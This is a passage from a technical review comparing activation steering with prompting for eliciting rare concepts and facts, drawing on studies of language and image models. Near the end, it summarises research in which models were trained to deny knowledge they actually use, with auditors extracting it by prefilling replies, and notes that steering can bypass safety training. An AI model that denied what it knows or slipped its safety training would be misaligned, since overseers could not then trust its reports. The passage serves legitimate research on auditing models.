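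Another explanation is how Bas and Novak built the vectors. They subtracted the activations for prompts that asked for the opposite or for neutral behaviour. Neuroticism has a natural opposite in emotional stability, so the subtraction should leave a fairly clean direction. Marie Curie has no opposite, so subtracting a neutral reply could leave a mixture of science, formality and French history. Better examples or a different layer might therefore help, and the researchers acknowledge that they tried only one.

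To test the explanation directly, a researcher could steer a model towards Marie Curie, ask where she studied and whom she married, and check the answers. If the steered model sounded like a physicist but got these facts wrong while the prompted model got them right, knowledge would be the problem. Bas and Novak rated only how well the replies fitted the role. The named figures are also among the most famous scientists in history, so the study can't show how well steering would work for an obscure one.

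Steering raised the rating for hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, one of the largest gains in the study. This result matters more for rare facts than the others do. A steering vector can evidently make a model invent things far more readily than a prompt that tells it to. The study did not test whether subtracting the same vector makes the model more accurate.

### A model built for steering

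Steerling-8B learned a direction for each concept on the Atlas list during training, so it should be easier to steer than a model that wasn't designed for steering.

The developer, Guide Labs, has an interest in showing that steering is more reliable. Its early test, reported in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), compared steering only with unsteered text, although the paper described prompting as often unreliable. A language model rated 2,000 replies on 100 concepts from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality rating from 1.633 to 1.371. The unsteered model had no reason to mention the concepts, so the test shows that steering has an effect but not that it works better than prompting.

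One of Nguyen's examples shows that a text can be full of a concept but contain few facts. An unsteered model was given a message from a tenant whose landlord had kept the deposit. It recommended a lawyer and mentioned mediation and arbitration, but didn't state the law of any particular place.

Madsen and colleagues later added the missing comparison and reported that the result was unfavorable to their model. They sampled 72 concepts at random and used a late version from the main stage of training. To prompt the model, they put the concept's label and description before the text it had to continue. Steering put more of the concept into the text, but prompting scored better overall because it damaged quality much less.

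The researchers then trained the model further, partly to fix this. In four short phases, they added a concept's direction during training at the tokens that expressed it. They rewarded the model for registering the concept and for giving more probability to words that are unusually common in text about it. To isolate the effect of these phases, they ran a short version of the further training with and without them:

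| Version of the model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before further training | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short run, no steering phases | Steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short run, with steering phases | Steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final run, with steering phases | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

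The steering phases mainly improved quality. Most of the gain in the concept rating came from the rest of the further training, which used better data and corrected several earlier mistakes.

The final steering score of 1.148 almost equals the prompting score of 1.156, but the steering score comes from a version of the model that had been trained further. That training improved the model on every general benchmark that Madsen and colleagues report, so it probably helped with prompts as well. They don't give a prompting score for the further-trained version. Both versions were also base models, which continue text and have had little or no training in following instructions. This puts prompting at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have in an ordinary chat model.

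These scores are not comparable with AxBench's, because Madsen and colleagues averaged each rating across replies and then took the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages. If half the replies got 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half got the reverse, both ratings would average 1 and their harmonic mean would be 1, although every reply was a failure. When Madsen and colleagues scored each reply separately, steering got 0.843 before the further training and 0.963 after it.

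In the earlier model, roughly a third of concepts never activated at any strength, meaning that the model didn't register them even while the researchers were adding their directions. This is the most relevant result for the long tail, but it is reported in only one sentence. Madsen and colleagues describe it as a failure on less frequent concepts, but they don't break the scores down by frequency. It is also unclear whether they mean a third of all the concepts or a third of the less frequent ones. If they mean a third of the 72 they sampled, the share for the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%.

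They attribute the failure to the absence of this kind of addition from the model's training. But it was also absent for common concepts, many of which did activate. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the training data had fewer examples of the rarer concepts, so the model learned weaker directions for them.

It is unclear whether the later training solved this. Madsen and colleagues report that the model now activates the target concept after a single addition, but they don't say for how many concepts this holds or how many still never respond. The steering phases may also work less well for rare concepts, because the list of typical words for a rare concept comes from fewer passages.

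### Better-chosen SAE features

AxBench's poor result for SAEs might be due to bad labels as much as bad features. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually responds to statistics, steering with it will produce statistics, and the judge will mark the output as a failure. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by choosing the labels differently. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts, and looked for features that were active mainly in posts with a particular tag. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each forum.

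Steering with these features worked much better. On several forums, the overall score was close to AxBench's scores for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, which were 0.602 and 0.580 on the two layers of Gemma-2-9B. AxBench's SAE vectors scored 0.191 and 0.140 there. However, Jørgensen and Hansen say steering was still not fully competitive with prompting. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical Neuronpedia label.

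In the researchers' results, steering came close to prompting at getting the concept into the text, so the remaining gap must come mostly from relevance and fluency. This fits their description of feature steering as controlled damage to the model. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some replies that matched the concept, so some of the low scores on AxBench may be too harsh.

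The improvement seems to come mostly from a better match between features and labels. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that AxBench put SAEs at a disadvantage by using one strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the improvement. The way Jørgensen and Hansen applied the features is also unlikely to explain it, because they fixed each feature at a set value, a method that Wu and colleagues had also tried and found worse on average than adding the vector.

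AxBench and this study also test different things. AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the SAE and keep the concepts it represents best. Their result shows that some features steer well, but someone who wants text about landlord-tenant law needs the SAE to have a feature for it, and that feature has to work.

Their procedure suggests the opposite for rare concepts. It ignores any tag with fewer than 50 posts because matches between features and rarer tags are too noisy to trust. They chose this threshold after trying several values, and the results were sensitive to it. They note that the cutoff probably also removes unpopular topics for which the SAE never learned a feature.

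### Vectors that copy a prompt

Since prompting works well, a steering method could try to reproduce a prompt's effect on the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured this effect in *Steer Like the LLM* by running a model on the same reply twice, once after a prompt that asked for a quality such as sycophancy and once after the plain question. The effect is the difference between the two sets of activations.

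They found that the effect is very uneven. A prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. Their method therefore lets the strength depend on the activation itself:

h' = h + α × max(0, h · v + b) × w

This adds a middle term to the earlier steering formula. Training sets v and b so that the term estimates how much the prompt would have changed the current token. For example, the method adds nothing at a token where h · v + b is −0.5, and adds 2αw at a token where it is 2.

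In their most successful version, Heyman and Vandeputte steered every layer with vectors trained to make the activations match those the prompt produced. For sycophancy in a small Llama model, the steered activations in the later layers were closer to those from the original prompt than the activations from a reworded prompt were.

These are the AxBench scores for layer 20 of each Gemma model. For the methods that act in every layer, "layer 20" refers only to the layer the concepts came from.

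| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1, one layer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Constant vector copying a prompt, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Constant vectors copying a prompt, every layer | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Variable vectors copying a prompt, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The full method beat prompting on both models. HyperSteer, an earlier method that trains a second network to compute the change from the prompt, also beat prompting on both, but by a smaller margin, scoring 0.742 and 1.091.

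Varying the strength from token to token accounted for only part of the improvement. On the larger model, constant vectors in every layer scored within 0.03 of prompting. Training them to copy the prompt's activations mattered more, since similar vectors trained only to make the example replies more likely scored 0.757. In a single layer of the smaller model, though, copying the activations lowered the score.

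Steering and prompting score closely enough for small advantages to matter. As in AxBench generally, the researchers could tune the strength of steering but used only one prompt per concept, written by GPT-4o-mini. On the larger model, where the gap is only 0.045, choosing the best of several prompts for each concept might reverse the result. On the smaller model, steering scored higher because it put more of the concept into the replies, but the replies were noticeably less relevant.

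The method also depends on the prompt it copies, because it needs a prompt that names the concept and example replies that include it. It can therefore make an existing effect more consistent, but it has little to copy if the model doesn't respond to the concept's name. In AxBench, a stronger model wrote the example replies, so some of the vectors' vocabulary may come from that model. The 500 concepts for each model are the same randomly sampled SAE labels as before, so this result doesn't test rare concepts either.

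### Using both together

A developer can combine prompting and steering. Heyman and Vandeputte tested the combination on format instructions, such as asking for a reply in a certain number of sections. A program, rather than a language model, checked whether the model had complied. For steering, they used a variable vector in one layer and trained it to make successful replies more likely. The table shows the share of replies that complied.

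| Model | Steering only | Prompting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 62.8% | 72.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.9% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 61.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.1% | 85.7% | 93.1% |

Adding the vector removed about half to two-thirds of the failures that remained with prompting alone. Other steering methods also helped when added to a prompt, with one exception on Gemma-2-9B. Adding steering usually reduced coherence slightly, but Mistral-7B's coherence rating fell more, from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

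Prompting and steering probably combine well because they do different things. Five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail such as the number of sections, and a single vector for "use sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. The prompt gives the number, and the vector makes the model more likely to follow the prompt. Adding inference-time intervention to a prompt with worked examples also slightly improved results on TruthfulQA.

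Combining a prompt with a vector in the same way might also work for a rare concept. The prompt could name landlord-tenant law in a particular city, while the vector kept the model from returning to general advice about renting. But format instructions are easy to understand, and the models already followed most of them, so a separate test would be needed to show whether a vector still helps when the model has little knowledge of the concept in the prompt.

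## Where does steering reach something that prompts miss?

Steering beats prompting most clearly in small image models that have seen few or no examples of what the researcher wants. The evidence from language models is weaker. A steering vector can make a model's answers fit the user's country better, but adding one sentence to the prompt helps more. When researchers hid knowledge in language models, text-based techniques recovered it best. None of these studies tested models on rare facts.

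### Image models trained on few examples

With a small image model, researchers can control exactly how often a concept appears in training. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) made simple pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". They used three shapes and three colours, always gave the two shapes different colours, and made 1,000 pictures of each of the 54 possible combinations. They then trained a text-to-image model with 3.7 million parameters on this set and used classifiers to check whether its pictures matched the request.

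The model was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the caption. To make a steering vector v, the researchers took pictures of the target, added noise to them, and adjusted v to make this error as small as possible:

error = average of ‖ε − ε̂(x, E(y) + v)‖²

Here x is a target picture with noise ε added, ε̂ is the model's estimate of that noise, and E(y) is the caption converted to numbers by a text encoder. The model's weights stay fixed. In a second version, the researchers added the vector deeper in the image network instead.

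With the balanced set, prompting and steering the encoded caption each produced the right picture more than 90% of the time. The researchers then gradually replaced the pictures that had a red shape at the back, which had made up a third of the set. Accuracy on "a red triangle behind a green square" fell slowly until pictures with a red shape at the back were about 1% of the set, then fell sharply. At that point about 540 of them were left, and about 30 of those showed the exact target if the remaining pictures were spread evenly. Below 1%, steering lost less accuracy than prompting.

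Steering outperformed prompting by the most when the researchers completely removed a concept from the training data. When no training picture showed a square in front, prompting could not produce the target, but steering the encoded caption produced it more than half the time. In some of these tests, however, every method, including steering, had a success rate close to zero.

The target in these tests was a rare combination of common parts. The model trained without any squares in front was still trained on about 18,000 squares at the back. It had to put a familiar shape in a new place, which is different from recalling something that appeared only a few times in its training data.

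The prompt was reasonably strong, since it used the same wording as the training captions. But steering had an advantage, because the researchers fitted the vector to pictures of the target, while the prompt included no examples. The vector for the encoded caption has 5,120 adjustable numbers, so it might have supplied part of the answer. The same concern arose with OptiPrompt, a closely related method, when it was used on BERT. A useful control would be to fit a vector to a shape absent from the model's training data, such as a star. If the steered model could then draw stars, the vector would be adding information that the model lacked.

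### Captions that leave out a detail

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues partly answer this concern with another experiment. They removed a detail, such as the colour of the back shape, from every training caption but left the pictures unchanged, then fitted vectors to pictures of the full target. If a vector could simply teach the model the target, it should have worked here too.

Steering did only slightly better than prompting. Both methods usually got the details mentioned in the captions right, but were close to chance on the one the captions left out. When the captions had mentioned fewer than two of the four details, average accuracy was below 30%. The vectors' success with scarce concepts therefore seems to depend on what the model had learned from its captions. This also shows a limit of steering, since the model had drawn red shapes throughout its training and neither method could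 reliably make it draw one.

Steering also helped when two concepts always appeared together. In one training set, the back shape was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts failed to separate the two concepts, while steering had moderate success at producing blue shapes that weren't circles and circles that weren't blue. But prompting did best when only the exact target combination was missing from an otherwise balanced training set, so steering doesn't have a general advantage on combinations the model hasn't seen.

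### Does the 1% threshold hold elsewhere?

The researchers found a similar threshold with 16,000 photographs of faces. When people in hats fell below about 1% of the set, the model became much worse at producing a man in a hat. At each point in this test, they reported the better of the two steering methods but had only one result for prompting, which favored steering.

The researchers also tried Stable Diffusion v1.5, a widely used image model that often failed to draw a beaker. A vector fitted to 200 pictures of beakers produced more convincing beakers. A vector for a person walking left often changed nothing and sometimes turned the person to the right. These tests are weaker evidence than the experiments with shapes because the researchers give sample pictures rather than success rates.

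The beaker example suggests that 1% isn't a general threshold. The word appears in about 52,000 of roughly two billion captions, or about one in 40,000, yet Stable Diffusion sometimes draws a beaker without steering. The number of examples may matter more than their share of the training data. The experiments with shapes don't show which matters more, because they all used training sets of the same size.

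### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

A model may also need more training before a prompt can bring out what it has learned. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could draw small blue circles, which they had not seen in training.

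Early in training, a model asked for a small blue circle tended to draw something closer to one of the three classes it had seen. When size differed more obviously than colour in the training pictures, for example, it drew small red circles. Later, its drawings shifted fairly suddenly towards the right answer. The model learned to control more obvious differences sooner.

Park and colleagues report that changing the model's internal state could produce small blue circles much earlier in training than the ordinary input could. They divide learning into a phase when the model has the ability but the ordinary input doesn't bring it out, and a later phase when that input works too. They hypothesize that other generative models also have abilities that ordinary inputs don't bring out.

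This is good evidence that a model can have an ability that its usual input doesn't elicit. The comparison with prompting is limited because the input was a short list of numbers for colour and size, so a user couldn't reword it, give examples or ask the model to think. With more training, the usual input also elicited the ability, so a developer with a half-trained model could train it further instead of steering it.

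No experiment here tests whether a rare fact in a large language model is like a concept in the first phase. The two might be similar, because the model has had few chances to learn either one.

### From shapes to facts

The image studies show that steering can help a model combine things it has learned separately. For example, a model can infer what a small blue circle looks like from pictures of small circles and blue circles. But a rare fact is usually a link that the model has to learn directly. Even a model that has learned a great deal about both Oasis and the Boardwalk can't combine that information to infer that the band first played at the club.

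Making the vector is also a problem. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues needed pictures of the target to make theirs, and they acknowledge that these may be hard to find in practice. Making a vector for a fact in the same way would require the fact itself, so using it would be an oracle test.

The frequencies are also very different. A fact that appeared in 1% of a language model's training text would be extremely common, whereas some of Kandpal and colleagues' questions had only about ten relevant documents in a huge collection.

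Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues explain steering's advantage as a mismatch between how the model represents words and how it represents pictures. The model can draw the target, but the caption doesn't get it to do so. The closest equivalent in language models may be Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies, where the models had memorised people's employers but prompting with a name alone didn't elicit them. A similar steering experiment on those models could test whether steering does.

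### Cultural knowledge

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) describes a gap between the cultural knowledge a model contains and the answers it gives when the prompt doesn't mention the country. For example, pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese for the colour of a pumpkin. It answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

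To measure the gap, the researchers wrote or collected nearly 12,000 two-choice questions covering the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. Some asked which name or city was most likely to be the user's. Others, written by OpenAI's o1-preview, covered food, drink, traditions and laws, and the rest came from CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge. They compared questions in the local language with English versions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey."

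Stating the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The gain was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 points for Gemma 2 27B, and it reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya-8b, a multilingual model. Adding a single word from the culture instead, such as the name of a local dish or currency, produced most of the gain.

For steering, the researchers used the smaller Gemma 2 model. They built difference-in-means vectors from questions with and without the country, and added them at one of the later layers. One set of vectors came from English questions and another from translated ones:

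| Questions | Country not stated | Vector from English questions | Vector from translated questions | Country stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 42.6% | 68.5% | 79.7% | 100% |
| Names | 60.7% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7% | 62.4% | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 86.0% |

Both vectors helped on every set of questions, but much less than a sentence in the prompt stating the country. The better vector achieved about 65% of the gain from that sentence on the city questions, but only about 30% on the last two sets, which depend more on knowing how people live.

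A vector made only from questions about names also improved answers about cities and customs. This suggests that the vector encodes a general assumption about where the user lives, and that the model's weights supply the local facts. The vector for the United States raised accuracy for that country from 59.9% to 74.3%, so the vectors weren't just favouring non-American answers.

The gap is not quite a recall failure, though, because a question like "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?" has no clear answer without information about the user. When the country was missing, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. Like the sentence, the vector mostly supplies information missing from the question, and it doesn't help the model recall a fact it had failed to retrieve.

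The knowledge wasn't rare either. The names were among the 100 most common for men or women in each country, and the cities were among the 20 largest.

### More varied stories, with fewer clichés

Steering compared better with prompting when the model wrote freely. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the same Gemma model 24 requests, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 replies to each. They measured how similar the replies were to one another, and GPT-4o compared pairs of replies for stereotypes and for faithfulness to the culture. These are averages over the five languages:

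| Measure | Country not stated | Steering | Country stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity between replies | 0.331 | 0.338 | 0.372 |
| Stereotyping | 0.007 | 0.146 | 0.220 |
| Faithfulness to the culture | 0.071 | 0.275 | 0.194 |

Stating the country in the prompt made the replies more alike, while steering had little effect on this. The difference appeared in all five languages, so it is the most certain of the three results. The stereotyping and faithfulness results are less certain. Without English, the stereotyping scores would be 0.143 for steering and 0.174 for prompting. Without Bengali, the faithfulness scores would be 0.230 for steering and 0.197 for prompting. Steered replies were more stereotyped than prompted ones in French and less faithful in Turkish.

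The researchers suggest that steering interferes less because it changes only newly generated tokens, at one late layer, while a sentence in the prompt affects all the processing that follows. That may be right, but the replies could also be more varied because steering pushes them less strongly towards the culture. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to compare steering and prompting when both add the same amount of local detail.

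The prompt was a weak baseline. "I live in Turkey" gives the model a country to consider but no instruction about how to use it. A developer could also ask for ordinary local details and no clichés, or mention the country only where it matters. Until someone tests prompts like these, the result shows only that steering avoids a side effect of one short prompt. People from the five countries would also be better judges than GPT-4o, and the researchers recommend a study with them.

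### Claims for universal steering

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering can improve a model's capabilities beyond standard prompting. When the study appeared in *Science*, Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method activates concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to".

The method trains a classifier to recognise a concept from a model's activations, then finds the direction in which changing those activations most affects the classifier's output. It calculates one direction for each layer and adds it to that layer's activations during generation. Unlike a linear probe, the classifier can use activation values that are informative only in combination.

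In one test, researchers asked Llama and Gemma models to repeat a Python program while steering them towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results, and the new vectors did better than those from four other methods. The researchers also ran 15 of the programs that received the highest rating, and 14 worked. This is impressive for a single fixed direction at each layer, but the test compared ways of making vectors and did not compare steering with prompting, which is how an ordinary user would get JavaScript.

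In a test closer to factual recall, researchers gave Llama 3.1 the question "What is Newton known for?", and its answer was about the physicist Isaac Newton. When they steered it towards Cam Newton, an American football player, the output stated that he played for the Carolina Panthers, was the first pick in the 2011 draft and lost Super Bowl 50 to Denver. These details are correct, although the researchers had made the steering vector only to distinguish the two people.

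This is a small piece of evidence against Bas and Novak's view that steering can't activate knowledge about a particular person. But both men are famous, the examples are few, and adding "Cam" to the question would be simpler. Steering could also override a clear question. When asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments and steered toward Isaac Newton, the model described "Cam Newton (1646-1727)" as an English mathematician. With vectors from an older method, it described the football player as a basketball champion.

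UC San Diego quotes the team as writing that models "know more than they express in responses". Part of their evidence is that classifiers on a model's activations detect false or harmful content better than the model does when asked directly. The difference was small when the task was to tell truthful replies from untruthful ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, the best classifiers scored 0.890, 0.909 and 0.888 for three models, while the models' own judgements scored 0.845, 0.892 and 0.887. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, so the gap may partly reflect that training.

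### A better way to make the vectors

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) later improved the method in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They tested 512 concepts from the earlier study in five groups: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method successfully steered about 95% of the concepts, while earlier methods steered less than half.

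Much of the gain came from changing which token's activations were used to make the vector. Among the last four tokens in every prompt, one gave a success rate of 10.3% on fears and 99% on moods, while another, two places earlier, gave 74.5% on fears and 72.5% on moods. Davarmanesh and colleagues let the choice vary by layer, picking the token with the highest attention to the words naming the concept. This alone raised average success from 49.3% to 78.2%.

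Hundreds of concepts that had seemed impossible to steer became steerable at a different token or layer, so a failed steering vector is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, just as a failed prompt is weak evidence that it lacks a fact. For the rarer concepts that never activated in Steerling-8B, the lack of activation is likewise weak evidence that the model lacks them.

The 95% figure compares the method with other steering methods, so it doesn't show that steering does better than a prompt. The vectors come from prompts. To make the vector for fear of marriage, the researchers put "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before 200 general statements and contrasted the activations with those for 200 statements without it. The method therefore depends on a working prompt, as Heyman and Vandeputte's does. The researchers chose the concepts by type, not by rarity.

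The main example given of something hard to reach with prompts is a behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid. Finding a prompt that gets past this training can be difficult, while steering acts on the behaviour directly. This may be an advantage when testing a model's safety, but it is little evidence that steering helps with rare facts, which nobody has trained the model to withhold.

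### Knowledge that researchers planted

It is often unclear whether a model has stored an ordinary fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt by planting the knowledge themselves. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information in their replies but deny knowing it when asked. One model, for example, gave replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender.

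They then gave the results of various techniques to a second language model, the auditor, and tested whether it could guess the secret. Some techniques used only text, and others used the first model's internals. The most effective techniques in all three settings were text-based and relied on prefilling the start of the first model's reply.

Access to a model's internals did not give the best results even when the model certainly had the knowledge. The text baseline was strong because the researchers designed several techniques for the purpose rather than relying on a direct question. The comparison was not only with steering, however, since some internal techniques only read a model's activations.

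Prefilling probably works better for hidden knowledge of this kind than for rare knowledge. The model easily uses the secret in its ordinary replies and has learned to deny it only when asked, so a prefilled opening may avoid the denial. With a rare fact, the weak point is more likely to be the link between the question and the answer, which a new opening does not strengthen. The general opening phrase that Sok and colleagues tried made almost no difference to factual accuracy.

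A secret also affects more of a model's replies than a long-tail fact does. If a model adjusts many replies to the user's gender, an auditor can collect clues from all of them. The name of Love and Money's bassist affects hardly anything except the answer to a question about the band.

Planted facts could still make a good test of rare knowledge if researchers added each invented fact to the training text between one and 20 times, without teaching the model to deny it, and then checked which facts the model had stored. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* already varied the number of repetitions in this way, but used further training to bring the facts out. Comparing the best prompt with the best steering vector at that step instead would show whether steering gains an advantage over prompting as facts become rarer.
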